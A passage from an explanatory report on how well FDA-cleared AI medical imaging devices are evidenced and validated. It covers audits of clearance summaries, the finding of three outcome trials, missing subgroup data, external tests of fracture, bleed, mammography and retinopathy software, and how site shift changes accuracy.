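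*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) found that 399 of the 1,614 entries on FDA's list were imaging systems, such as ultrasound machines and CT and MRI scanners with some AI inside, rather than diagnostic programs. There is little reason to expect a trial with deaths as the endpoint for a scanner that uses a neural network to reduce noise.

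"No study reported" describes the 180 devices whose makers did not say whether they had run a study. Some may have run a good one and left it out of the summary. "No study found" is even weaker evidence that no study exists, because it depends on where and how well a team searched.

These distinctions are easily lost when people repeat the numbers. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026), an article on misleading language about AI, cites Windecker's audit for the claim that 24% of devices had no clinical performance study and that 44% had studies "not reported publicly". But the 44% consists of the 24% with no study and the 20% whose makers did not say whether they had done one. It is unknown whether any of that 20% have unpublished studies. AuntMinnie left the word "published" out of its headline, and so described devices without published validation as having no validation at all.

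FDA's reviewers also see more than the public does, including full test reports and the maker's answers to their questions. FDA sometimes publishes a decision summary, its own account of the evidence and its reasoning, but *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found one for only 46 of the 903 devices in Windecker's audit. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026), an audit of products for children, likewise acknowledges that its authors could not determine the full evidence FDA had considered.

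The special controls for CADe, CADx and CADt software require performance testing. If the summary for one of these products contains no results, the maker most likely did the testing but the public can't see it. For other types of device, an outsider often can't tell whether the maker did any testing.

The number of devices also depends on when and how they are counted. Lunde counted 1,357 through December 5, 2025. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports 1,430 through the end of that month, from a copy of the list downloaded in March. A few weeks of new decisions explain part of the difference, and FDA's delay in adding devices probably explains most of the rest. Alshahrani merged successive versions of the same product, which reduced the 1,614 entries on the newest list to 1,195 devices. Counting versions separately can change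 the percentage of devices with a trial. If a company ran one trial and then got four updates cleared, its product may count as one device with a trial and four without.

### Checking the figure of three

Lunde found that only three devices had trials with patient outcomes. This finding, which is in the paper's title, is the most quotable result in any of the audits, but it usually gets too little scrutiny.

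Lunde and five co-authors searched in three ways. A program collected trial registration numbers from FDA's summary pages. A second search looked in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for device and company names combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". The team then used the registration numbers to look for publications. People checked trials by hand only after the automated searches found them.

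This method predictably misses some trials. A maker writes its summary when it seeks clearance, so the summary can't include the registration number of a trial that starts later. PubMed searches cover titles, abstracts and index terms, so they miss the many papers that name the product only in the methods section. When Antonissen and colleagues searched PubMed by company and product name, they found 274 new papers that qualified. A manual search of company websites and a product register added another 147, more than a third of the total. Lunde also acknowledges that the team could not access some FDA summaries in full and did not search systematically for unregistered studies.

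At least one very large trial, MASAI, appears to be missing from the 34 trials in Lunde's paper. MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to have their screening mammograms read with or without AI support. It began in 2021 and used Transpara, software that FDA first cleared in 2018. Lunde's paper cites an early MASAI publication in its introduction, but its table shows no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States. Unless MASAI is the one trial whose location the team could not determine, or the team misclassified it, the search missed it.

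The number of randomized trials also looks too low. Lunde describes 62% of the 34 studies as observational, so at most 13 were randomized trials. Chouffani El Fassi's team had counted 22 devices with randomized trials on a list less than half as long. In radiology, Lunde's search linked 3 of 1,059 devices to any registered trial, compared with 12 of 126 in cardiovascular medicine. Radiology companies may run fewer trials, but such a large difference could also arise because they seldom put registration numbers in their summaries.

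Finding MASAI would have raised the count of 34, but it might not have raised the count of 3. The team counted a trial toward the 3 only if its primary endpoint, the main result it set out to measure, was an outcome such as death, serious illness, hospital admission or quality of life. MASAI's primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds. A strict reader could call that a stand-in for what happens to patients later. A trial that measured deaths only as a secondary endpoint would not count either.

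Cardiology is a good place to look for other omissions. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025) reviews trials whose outcomes include deaths and hospitalizations. Matching such trials by hand to the products on FDA's list would test Lunde's figure better than another automated search.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in two other ways. Lunde calls all 34 studies "registered prospective trials", but the paper's own table lists 4 of them as retrospective, so no more than 30 were prospective in design. The team probably selected studies by prospective registration, which means that researchers register their plan before they start, and they can do that even for a study of stored scans. The team also included trials regardless of whether they had published any results, and only 12 had posted results in the registry, so a registered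 trial that measures a patient outcome may not have produced an answer yet.

Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials the team found, and only 9 of the trials enrolled more than 500 people. In 28, the primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patient outcomes.

The search found three devices with outcome trials, but it may have missed others. The broader conclusion would hold even if it missed nine out of every ten, because the true number would still be only about 30, or 2% of the list. Lunde has no comparison group of devices without AI, so the count can't show that AI makers do worse than other device companies. Outcome trials may be just as rare for non-AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

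### Missing results for groups of patients

Software can be accurate on average and still do badly for some groups of patients. To check for this, a buyer needs to know who was in the test set and how the software performed for each group, but makers rarely publish either.

Lin and colleagues found demographic information for only 31 of the 691 devices. For 13 of those 31, racial or ethnic minorities made up less than a fifth of the study participants. Makers reported performance separately by patient group for 60 devices. They reported it by sex for 49 devices, by age for 37 and by race or ethnicity for 17, and one maker reported it by skin tone.

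Windecker and colleagues found more subgroup reporting than Lin's team did. Of 903 devices, 145 had some information on sex subgroups and 117 had some on age subgroups. Windecker's team appears to have accepted any such information, while Lin's team looked for separate performance results by subgroup. Even by the looser standard, about five-sixths of the devices had no information on sex subgroups.

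Registered trials are not much better. Of the 34 in Lunde's audit, 9 reported any subgroup analysis and 3 examined race or ethnicity. Almost all excluded children, and several excluded pregnant women or people who did not speak English, although hospital emergency departments have to treat all of these patients.

FDA's rules partly explain the missing demographic data. The special controls for radiology software give examples of subgroups based on related diseases and how the images were acquired, but not on sex or race. A maker can break down its results by scanner model without reporting the patients' demographics.

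Study size is the other obstacle, and publishing more wouldn't remove it. In a study with the median 300 cases, half of them with the disease, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients contributes 15 people who are sick. If the software flags 14 of them, its sensitivity in that group is 93%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to almost 100%. The study can't rule out that the software misses nearly a third of the sick patients in that group. Makers would need much larger test sets, or extra patients from small groups, to say anything useful about those groups.

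Reporting of subgroup results has improved. Lin and colleagues found such results for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared later. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, found a similar trend in more recent documents. They screened 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for terms such as "bias" and "robustness", and kept 519 for closer reading. Among those 519, the share with evidence on fairness, typically a subgroup analysis, rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

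These percentages are higher than they would be for all 1,105 summaries, because they are based on only the 519 that passed a screen for this kind of evidence. Over the five years, 130 summaries contained evidence on fairness, which is 25% of the 519 but only 12% of the 1,105. Salih and colleagues caution that a maker may have done an analysis without including it in the summary.

### Journal articles about European products

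The two European audits show that a finding of "no evidence" can quickly go out of date. In 2020, van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed paper for 64 of 100 products. Most of the 100 were very new. Of the 94 with a known launch date, 64 had gone on sale since the start of 2018.

Antonissen and colleagues could follow 85 of the same products to March 2023, by which time the share with at least one paper had risen from 39% to 81%. For many of these products, evidence was eventually published, but hospitals could buy the software for years before that. This delay may explain why Lin and colleagues found papers for 44% of the US devices cleared before 2021 but only 32% of those cleared later.

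Both European teams sorted the papers with a six-level scale that radiologists have used since the 1990s to judge imaging methods. Level 1 covers technical questions, such as whether the software gives the same answer twice. Level 2 covers the software's accuracy when it works alone. Level 3 covers whether radiologists make better diagnoses with it, and level 4 whether using it changes treatment. Level 5 covers patient outcomes, and level 6 covers cost and benefit to society.

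Most papers reach only level 2. In the first audit, 22% of papers reached level 3 or above, and in the second, 24% did. Because the second audit found many more papers, the share of products with at least one such study still rose, from 18% to 31%. Only 16% of the newer papers were prospective, and fewer than half were independent of the company selling the product.

A low level of evidence is sometimes acceptable. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that if software only takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, proof of accuracy may be enough, and an outcome trial would mostly make the product more expensive. The argument is weaker for software marketed as finding disease that radiologists miss, because its purpose is to change what happens to the patient.

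Counting papers is also a crude way to measure evidence, because a product counts as having peer-reviewed support once anyone publishes a study of it, even if the study shows that the product works badly.

### Why missing evidence does not mean poor accuracy

These teams counted documents and did not run the software on any scans, so they can't estimate how many cleared products are inaccurate. A device with an almost empty summary may be excellent. *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) notes that Lunde's results do not indicate that the other devices are unsafe or ineffective, or that FDA's oversight was deficient. Ren and colleagues looked for a link between missing studies and later recalls, but their estimates were too uncertain to show whether one exists.

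The mostly high scores that Windecker's team collected also call for caution, because the makers chose to publish them and had usually designed the tests themselves. Companies with weaker results had less reason to put them in a public summary, so nobody can estimate the typical accuracy of cleared products from the minority with published figures.

The audits provide strong evidence of a failure of disclosure. Teams using different methods and lists of products all found that basic facts were missing for a large share of them. That is a problem even if every product works, because a hospital can't use the public record to tell a good one from a bad one. It can't compare two bleed detectors if only one maker published a sensitivity, or judge whether the test patients resembled its own if the maker didn't describe them. FDA could fix much of this without asking for new studies, by requiring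 makers to publish the sample size, sites, patient characteristics and main results of the tests they already submit. Until then, a careful buyer has to ask the maker for the full test report or run the software on its own scans.

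## Cleared products tested at other hospitals

Several hospitals have run cleared software on their own scans and published the results. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested an Aidoc product for finding neck fractures on CT scans. It caught 55% of the fractures in their scans, compared with 92% in the test behind its clearance. The product did considerably better elsewhere, so the Wisconsin result isn't typical even of this product, though it is often taken as typical of cleared AI.

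### Whose scans, and who runs the test

Developers start with internal validation, training a network on most of their scans and testing it on the rest. Both sets come from the same hospitals, so the score tends to be higher than it would be elsewhere. External validation uses data from hospitals that took no part in building the system.

A maker's own test at several sites may or may not include hospitals that supplied its training data. Aidoc tested the 2024 version of its neck fracture software on 487 scans from six US sites. The 510(k) summary published by FDA (2024) describes these scans as "distinct in time or center" from the training scans. Under that wording, the same hospital could have supplied scans for both training and testing, as long as they came from different periods. The maker also decides which scans to leave out of the test.

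Local validation is a test on the patients, scanners and workflow of the hospital that will use the software. The Wisconsin study was a local validation for Wisconsin, but for a hospital in Ohio it is an external validation done elsewhere. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues warn in *The Challenge Dataset* that such results do not necessarily predict how the software will perform at the next hospital.

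At a community health system near Toronto, a team tested software that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays. Its outside developer had reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%. On local X-rays, sensitivity was about 21 percentage points lower than reported and specificity about 10 points lower. Sensitivity was about 43 points lower on X-rays with critical findings, although there were only 40 of those. The test needed about 400 images, or 1% of the X-rays the site takes in a year.

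### Neck fractures on CT

Aidoc's fracture software reached the US market in May 2019 as a triage product, with Aidoc's brain bleed software as its predicate. According to the 510(k) summary in Innolitics' *K190896* (2019), the two products differed only in the images used to train them. Aidoc tested the fracture software on 186 stored scans from three sites. Its sensitivity was 91.7% and its specificity was 88.6%, which works out to 66 of 72 fractures caught and 101 of 114 other scans left unflagged.

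Ridley (2021) reported the Wisconsin test in *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?* Andrew Voter and colleagues ran the software on 1,904 scans. It caught 67 of 122 fractures, or 54.9%, and raised 106 false alarms. (Ridley also writes that it missed over half of the fractures, but it missed 55 of 122, or 45%.) A neuroradiologist, a specialist in scans of the head and spine, had also read every scan, and the team had disagreements between the two independently adjudicated. Nobody looked again for fractures that both had missed, so the true sensitivity could be lower than 54.9%.

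Small, Osler and colleagues (2021) tested the same product at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts and its affiliates in *CT Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Using a Convolutional Neural Network*. They used scans from 2015 to 2018, before the hospital installed the software, so the radiologists had read them without its help. They included only patients who had an MRI within 48 hours of the CT. Two neuroradiologists used the CT, the MRI and the software's output to decide who had a fracture. The software detected 109 of the 143 fractures (76%), while the radiologists had detected 133 (93%).

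Researchers at the University of Washington counted only acute fractures. In their abstract in *2024 ARRS Annual Meeting* (2024), the software caught 90 of 108, or 83%. Aidoc's website has what appears to be the finished version of the same study, in which the software caught 96 of 108, or 89%, compared with 95% for the radiologists. The reason for the six additional detections is unclear. In a study with only about 100 fractures, revising a few cases can change the sensitivity by several percentage points.

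| Test | Scans | Fractures | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's test for the 2019 clearance, in Innolitics | 186 | 72 | 91.7% | 88.6% |
| Wisconsin, in Ridley | 1,904 | 122 | 54.9% | 94.1% |
| Massachusetts, Small and colleagues | 665 | 143 | 76% | 97% |
| Washington, in *2024 ARRS Annual Meeting* | 2,663 | 108 (acute) | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| Maker's test for the 2024 clearance, in FDA | 487 | 202 | 92.1% | 92.6% |

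All three hospital groups found lower sensitivity and higher specificity than the maker did in 2019. People who quote the Wisconsin study usually leave out the higher specificity.

### Working through the Massachusetts result

The Massachusetts test gives enough detail to estimate where its gap of 15 points in sensitivity came from.

Chance could account for some of the drop, because the maker's test had only 72 fractures and the hospital's had 143. With samples of those sizes, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 25 points. So the drop is real, but it might be less than half as large as it looks. Small and colleagues also quote a much bigger test by the maker, which found a sensitivity of 95.8% on about 8,000 scans from 47 sites, and they give a 95% confidence interval of 95.7% to 95.9%. Something is wrong with that calculation, because even 4,000 fractures would give an interval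 about six times as wide.

The stricter reference standard explains few of the software's misses. MRI can reveal fractures that are nearly invisible on CT, but the radiologists worked from the same CT scans as the software and missed only 10 of the 143 fractures. The software caught at least 7 of those 10, so at least 31 of its 34 misses were fractures that radiologists had reported in routine work. It caught at most 102 (77%) of the 133 fractures that the radiologists caught, compared with 109 (76%) of all 143.

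The study excluded 162 scans that the software could not process, which if anything made the software look better. Nearly all had been imported from other hospitals without the labels the software needed to find them in the archive. Of these patients, 35 had a fracture, and counting them as unflagged lowers sensitivity to 61% (109 of 178). Small and colleagues expect far fewer such failures in live use, when the maker's support staff are on hand. This is plausible for scans that the hospital takes itself.

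The operating threshold may explain a large part of the gap. In the clearance test, the software left 89% of unfractured necks unflagged, and in Massachusetts it left 97%. Software that flags less often also misses more fractures. Aidoc's 2024 version was cleared with five threshold settings, and FDA's summary reports a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 86.0% at the most cautious setting, compared with 86.1% and 95.1% at the other extreme. Sensitivity therefore falls by roughly one point for each point of specificity gained. If the 2019 version behaved similarly, 8 extra points of specificity would lower sensitivity by about 8 points, or half the gap. This estimate is rough. It uses figures from a newer version of the software, and specificity could also have been higher in Massachusetts because the healthy necks there were easier to recognize.

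The remaining gap comes from harder cases and from limits of the software, which are difficult to separate. The network detects thin dark lines in bone. In one patient, two vertebrae had slipped out of line and were compressing the spinal cord, an emergency that is obvious to a radiologist. The software did not flag the scan because displaced bones do not appear as a thin dark line. One could call this a hard case or a design flaw.

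If a product performs worse at a hospital because the cases there are harder, the hospital can expect the worse performance to continue, since it will keep receiving the same kinds of patients. The harder cases do give the maker a good answer to the accusation that it exaggerated.

The Wisconsin gap, at 37 points, is too large to explain in the same way. Allowing for chance, it could be as small as about 26 points. The software's specificity was only 5 or 6 points above the maker's figure, so the threshold probably explains only a small share of the gap. Chronic fractures were overrepresented among the misses, as were fractures of the vertebral body and of osteophytes, the bony spurs that grow on aging spines. But sensitivity would reach the maker's 91.7% only if 49 of the 55 missed fractures were excluded, and it is hard to believe that so many were of a kind absent from the maker's test.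 Voter's team found no significant link between the errors and the scanner model, the place of imaging or the reason for the scan.

Healed fractures don't need an urgent reading, so old fractures matter less for triage than the headline figure implies. A hospital that wants the software only to speed up urgent cases should give more weight to the Washington figures, which cover acute fractures. The difference between the abstract's 83% and the maker's 92% could be due to chance.

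Aidoc has since replaced the software used in these tests. The 2024 version caught 92.1% of fractures in Aidoc's own test. Aidoc had tested the previous version only on scans without contrast dye, and had excluded those with motion or severe metal artifacts. For the new test, it dropped those restrictions and allowed slices up to 5 mm thick, which show less detail. Sensitivity on slices of 2 to 5 mm was still 88.3%. This looks like a real improvement, but the evidence comes from Aidoc, as did the 91.7% figure in 2019.

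*Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, published in January 2026, likewise reports a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 91.9% for software that detects acute neck fractures. The study used scans of 328 patients from a US hospital and two teleradiology companies, one American and one French. Four radiologists set the reference standard. Nearly half of the patients had a fracture, so they were not typical of emergency patients.

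### Brain bleeds on CT

The largest recent test of bleed detection comes from Emory University. In *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025) examined how one commercial product performed across patient groups and types of bleed. Willemink gives the main results in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*. The study used 101,944 head CTs from 17 hospitals, and specificity was 97.6%. Sensitivity was good for fresh, extensive bleeds but lower for small or older bleeds and those confined to one compartment of the head. Sensitivity among outpatients was 72.2%.

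Willemink does not name the product, so readers can't check these figures against those in its clearance. For comparison, Aidoc's goal when it tested BriefCase in 2018 was 80% for all patients together. A product can meet such a goal overall and still fall well short of it for outpatients, who contribute few of the bleeds. Yet an early alert could save the most time for outpatients, because their scans often wait longest for a reading.

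The reference standard limits what the study can prove, despite its size. The team used a language model to extract the diagnosis from each radiologist's report, with manual adjudication. This was a sensible choice, since re-reading 100,000 scans would have been impractical. But if the radiologist missed a bleed, the method would count a false alarm if the software caught it and a correct result if the software missed it too.

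Smaller studies can use a better standard, but they are often less realistic in other ways. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) compared RAPID ICH with a first-year radiology resident at a Danish hospital. All the scans came from one machine. The researchers describe their emergency patients as unselected, but they left out scans with motion artifacts, which would tend to exclude confused patients with head injuries, who find it hardest to lie still.

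### Mammograms at a cancer center

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested ScreenPoint Medical's mammography product, Transpara 1.7.4, before putting it into use. Many of the center's patients have already had breast cancer or have a high lifetime risk of it. Sarah Eskreis-Winkler presented the results in December 2025, and AuntMinnie reported them in *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025).

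The team sorted screening mammograms into four groups of 200 by what doctors later diagnosed. Among the mammograms on which radiologists had caught cancer, the software rated 73% as high risk and 19% as intermediate. The maker's benchmark was for more than 90% to be rated "elevated" risk. The software passed with 92% if "elevated" includes intermediate, but fell 17 points short if it means only high risk. AuntMinnie's article doesn't define the term, but it uses "elevated" and "intermediate" as separate categories when describing whether the software marked the right spot, which suggests the stricter meaning. Buyers who rely on a benchmark should find out which scores count as a pass before running the test.

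The software also gave a high-risk score to 36% of the mammograms in which radiologists had seen nothing suspicious but which were followed by a cancer diagnosis within 18 months. This could be valuable because a second look might catch those cancers, but it depends on how many healthy women would get the same score. The article gives no result for the two cancer-free groups.

Earlier tests of mammography software were more favorable. Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues (2022), in *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation*, found 13 external validations on real screening mammograms, 10 of which tested commercial products. Five compared the software alone with radiologists, and the software was more accurate in three and less accurate in two. Radiologists did better with the software than without it in all five studies that compared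 the two. But none of the 13 studies was prospective, and nine selected patients in ways that risked bias or made their relevance to ordinary screening doubtful. Only two used cancer registries to check which women later turned out to have cancer.

### Seven eye-screening systems on the same photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and screening programs look for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the back of the eye. Some products read the photographs without a doctor, so if they miss the disease, no doctor reviews the photographs afterward to catch the mistake.

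The first two such products the FDA authorized had done well in their trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a review article, gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for IDx-DR, and 96% and 88% for EyeArt.

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, ran seven systems on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Compared with the original grades given by Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) staff, the systems had sensitivities from 51% to 86% and specificities from 60% to 84%. The researchers had told the companies in advance about the camera and the rule for referring patients, and let them adjust their software.

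One of the seven systems had FDA authorization. It was almost certainly EyeArt, because its maker took part and the maker of IDx-DR did not. The team agreed to hide which score belonged to which company, so EyeArt's drop from 96% could be anywhere from 10 to 45 points.

Part of that drop would come from different thresholds for referral. The VA refers patients with any retinopathy, even a single bulge in a tiny vessel, while the trials counted only disease that was worse than mild. The VA grades were also imperfect. Eye specialists regraded 735 screening visits and found that the VA graders had caught only 82% of the patients who should have been referred. Judged by the specialists' grades, two of the systems caught 93% but raised more false alarms than the VA graders, and a third did about as well as the graders on both measures.

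The differences between the systems are harder to excuse, because all seven analyzed the same photographs and were judged against the same standard. One system detected only 32 of 43 cases (74%) of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, which can cause severe vision loss. With so few cases the percentage is imprecise, but the VA graders detected every one. All seven systems were in clinical use somewhere or had a regulator's permission at the time. The software dates from about 2020, and the companies may have fixed these faults since. Testing products on the same images is still the best way to show that two authorized products are not interchangeable.

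### Which tests get published

The published tests are not a fair sample of all products or hospitals, and some of the selection favors the makers. Lee's team invited 23 companies and promised to conceal their scores, but only 5 took part. Some of the other 18 presumably expected to do badly. Makers also help write some studies. For example, *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (McLouth, Elstrott and colleagues, 2021) lists the product's maker, Avicenna.AI, among its authors' affiliations. Aidoc's website displays the study that found 89%. Lunde argues that negative findings about medical AI are seldom published.

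Selective publication can also make cleared products look worse than they are. Journals and news sites will want a university hospital's finding that a product has a sensitivity of 55%, while a hospital that finds its new software performs as advertised has little reason to write up the result. Nobody knows how many tests of either kind remain unpublished, so averaging the published drops in performance would not give the typical drop for a cleared product.

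Publication is also slow. The Washington researchers used scans from the winter of 2020–21 and presented their abstract in 2024, the year FDA cleared a new version of the software.

### Research algorithms are a different population

Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng of Johns Hopkins University reviewed 86 algorithms for diagnosis from images, each tested on both internal and external data. Ridley reported in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* that 70 of the 86 did worse on the external data. If the change of data had made no difference, about half, or 43, would have done worse by chance, so the review is good evidence that such algorithms tend to do worse on external data.

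The drop in AUC that Yu's team measured varied widely. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports that 42 algorithms lost at least 0.05 and 21 of these lost at least 0.10. For nearly half of the algorithms, AUC changed by less than 0.05 in either direction. A few improved, but Yu's team advised readers to distrust those improvements. The study with the largest improvement used very straightforward external images from a public collection.

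This is weak evidence about cleared products, because the algorithms came from research papers. Many researchers stop work on an algorithm when the paper appears, but a company that sells software to hundreds of hospitals has to make it run on their scanners, and the special controls require the company to test it on different kinds of equipment. Yu's team also measured the fall in performance from an internal test, which tends to overstate performance. A clearance figure often comes from a test at several sites, so it may already reflect some of that fall.

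Cleared products could also do worse than the review suggests, because a change in AUC doesn't show whether the threshold is badly placed. The neck fracture software may have ranked scans nearly as well in Massachusetts as in the maker's test but missed more fractures because its threshold was too high for the scans there.

### Two failures that were not cleared devices

Lunde's paper illustrates the dangers of cleared but untested AI with two famous failures. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, a feature of Epic's hospital records software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the paper, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. This is a very poor result for a warning system, but Epic supplied the model without FDA clearance, so the case can't show that FDA's review fails to catch bad products.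 It does show what hospitals may install when no regulator has reviewed the software.

The other is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. According to Lunde's paper, hospitals abroad adopted it "after FDA clearance". This appears to be a mistake, because IBM sold Watson for Oncology as decision support, outside the device process, and the paper gives no 510(k) number for it. The paper reports that Watson agreed with 33% of doctors' decisions in Denmark and with 12% for stomach cancer in China. Low agreement is a bad sign, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Doctors in different countries follow different guidelines and have different drugs available, and the agreement rates don't show who was right.

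## Why accuracy changes from one hospital to another

Aidoc's neck fracture software caught 92% of fractures in the company's own test and 55% in Wisconsin. If a program and its threshold stay the same, a gap too large to be chance must come from differences in the patients, in how the hospital scans them, or in how researchers decide who has the disease. Each is a form of site shift, a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data at a new hospital.

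### Four kinds of site shift

Write X for an image and Y for the correct answer, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Every hospital has a joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each combination of image and disease turns up there. Site shift means that the new hospital's P(X, Y) differs from that of the data on which the developers built or tested the software. The distribution splits into two parts:

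P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y) is how common the disease is. P(X | Y) is what the images look like among patients with the disease and, separately, among patients without it. Sensitivity depends only on the images of patients with the disease, and specificity only on the images of patients without it. AUC compares the two groups, so it depends on both sets of images but not on how common the disease is. PPV depends on both sets of images and on how common the disease is.

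This split suits diagnosis because the disease causes how the image looks. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest testing this by imagining that someone edits the image. A biopsy result would stay the same, but an outline that a radiologist draws on the image would change. Their classification, slightly condensed, has four kinds of shift that matter to a hospital.

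| What differs | Example | Sensitivity and specificity | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Fewer patients have a bleed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |
| Mix of cases | The bleeds are smaller | Sensitivity falls | Falls | Falls |
| Scanner and protocol | The slices are thicker | Either can move | Can move | Can move |
| Definition of disease | "Possible pneumonia" counts as pneumonia | Measured values move | Measured value moves | Measured value moves |

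Some papers split the distribution the other way, into P(X) × P(Y | X). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines "covariate shift" as a change in the mix of images while P(Y | X), the chance of disease given an image, stays the same. But P(Y | X) usually changes when prevalence does, because the same faint shadow is less likely to be pneumonia where pneumonia is rare.

The mix of cases includes the healthy patients. Castro and colleagues give the example of photographs of skin lesions that were biopsied. Doctors biopsy only the lesions that worry them, so a test set built from biopsies leaves out ordinary moles. Software could easily have lower specificity on such a set than in a clinic that photographs every mole.

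Prevalence and the mix of cases often change together. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centers in seven countries. At specialist cancer centers, 26% of patients had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% at the other centers. Prevalence alone should leave AUC unchanged, but every model had a higher AUC at the cancer centers (0.90 to 0.95, against 0.85 to 0.93), so something else must have differed too. The paper also cites a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for the mix of patients raised the 0.64 to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to tell apart.

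Scanners and protocols affect an image's resolution and contrast, the patient's position and the markings in the corners, according to *RadEdit* (2023). Such changes can shift all of the software's scores without changing their order. If a new scanner lowered every score by 0.1, AUC would stay the same because it depends only on the order, but fewer scans would pass the threshold, so sensitivity would fall and specificity would rise. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026), a study of software that grades liver scarring, therefore reports how well a threshold carries over separately from how well the software ranks patients.

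Measured accuracy can change with the definition of disease, even when the software gives the same output for every scan. In one exercise that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven expert radiologists labeled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. A product's score would depend on which radiologist's labels counted as correct.

A hospital can't easily tell from the software's output which kind of shift it has. If the share of flagged scans doubles, the disease may have become more common, or a new scanner may be raising the scores. Rescaling the scores is a common remedy for a change in prevalence, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that it works only if nothing else has shifted. If a hospital rescaled for a rise in disease when the scanner was the cause, it would introduce a second error into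 the scores.

### Prevalence on its own

The effect of prevalence can be worked out exactly:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose that a product has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% everywhere, and that three hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

| Patients with the disease | Diseased patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | PPV |
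|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% |

At the third hospital, 11 of every 12 flags are false, although the software tells sick patients from healthy ones as well as it did at the first. Most flags are false because 990 of the patients are healthy and only 10 are sick. As with Aidoc's test of its bleed software, a PPV from a test set where half the patients are sick does not show how many alerts will be right on a normal shift.

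Where the disease is less common, an unflagged patient is also less likely to have it. One unflagged patient in 10 has the disease at the first hospital, compared with one in 892 at the third.

### Thicker slices

Hospitals choose how thick to make the slices of a CT scan. A thick slice averages everything inside it, so a small nodule blends with the air-filled lung above and below it and looks fainter.

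In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) simulated changes in slice thickness and radiation dose on 21 chest CTs containing 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked. An openly available network found 57 of the nodules (45%) on the original scans. After Soliman averaged neighboring slices to imitate 5 mm slices, the network found 33 (26%). Imitating 3 mm slices or adding noise to imitate a lower radiation dose made little difference, and the network still found 52 or 53 nodules in each of those conditions.

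This was a small pilot study of one research network. The network was trained on LUNA16, which was drawn from the same archive as the test scans, so its surprisingly low starting sensitivity of 45% suggests a problem with the set-up. The direction of the effect is believable because it follows from the physics, but the size may be quite different for a commercial product. For example, Aidoc's own 2024 test found only a modest loss on thicker slices for neck fractures.

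### Shortcuts

A network learns whatever features of its training images help predict the answer. If one X-ray machine is used for the sickest patients, those features will include traces the machine leaves in the image. Researchers call reliance on such clues shortcut learning. It can produce excellent scores at the hospitals that supplied the training data and poor ones elsewhere.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for shortcuts in networks they trained themselves. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The share labeled pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both,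 then tested all three on images not used in training. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
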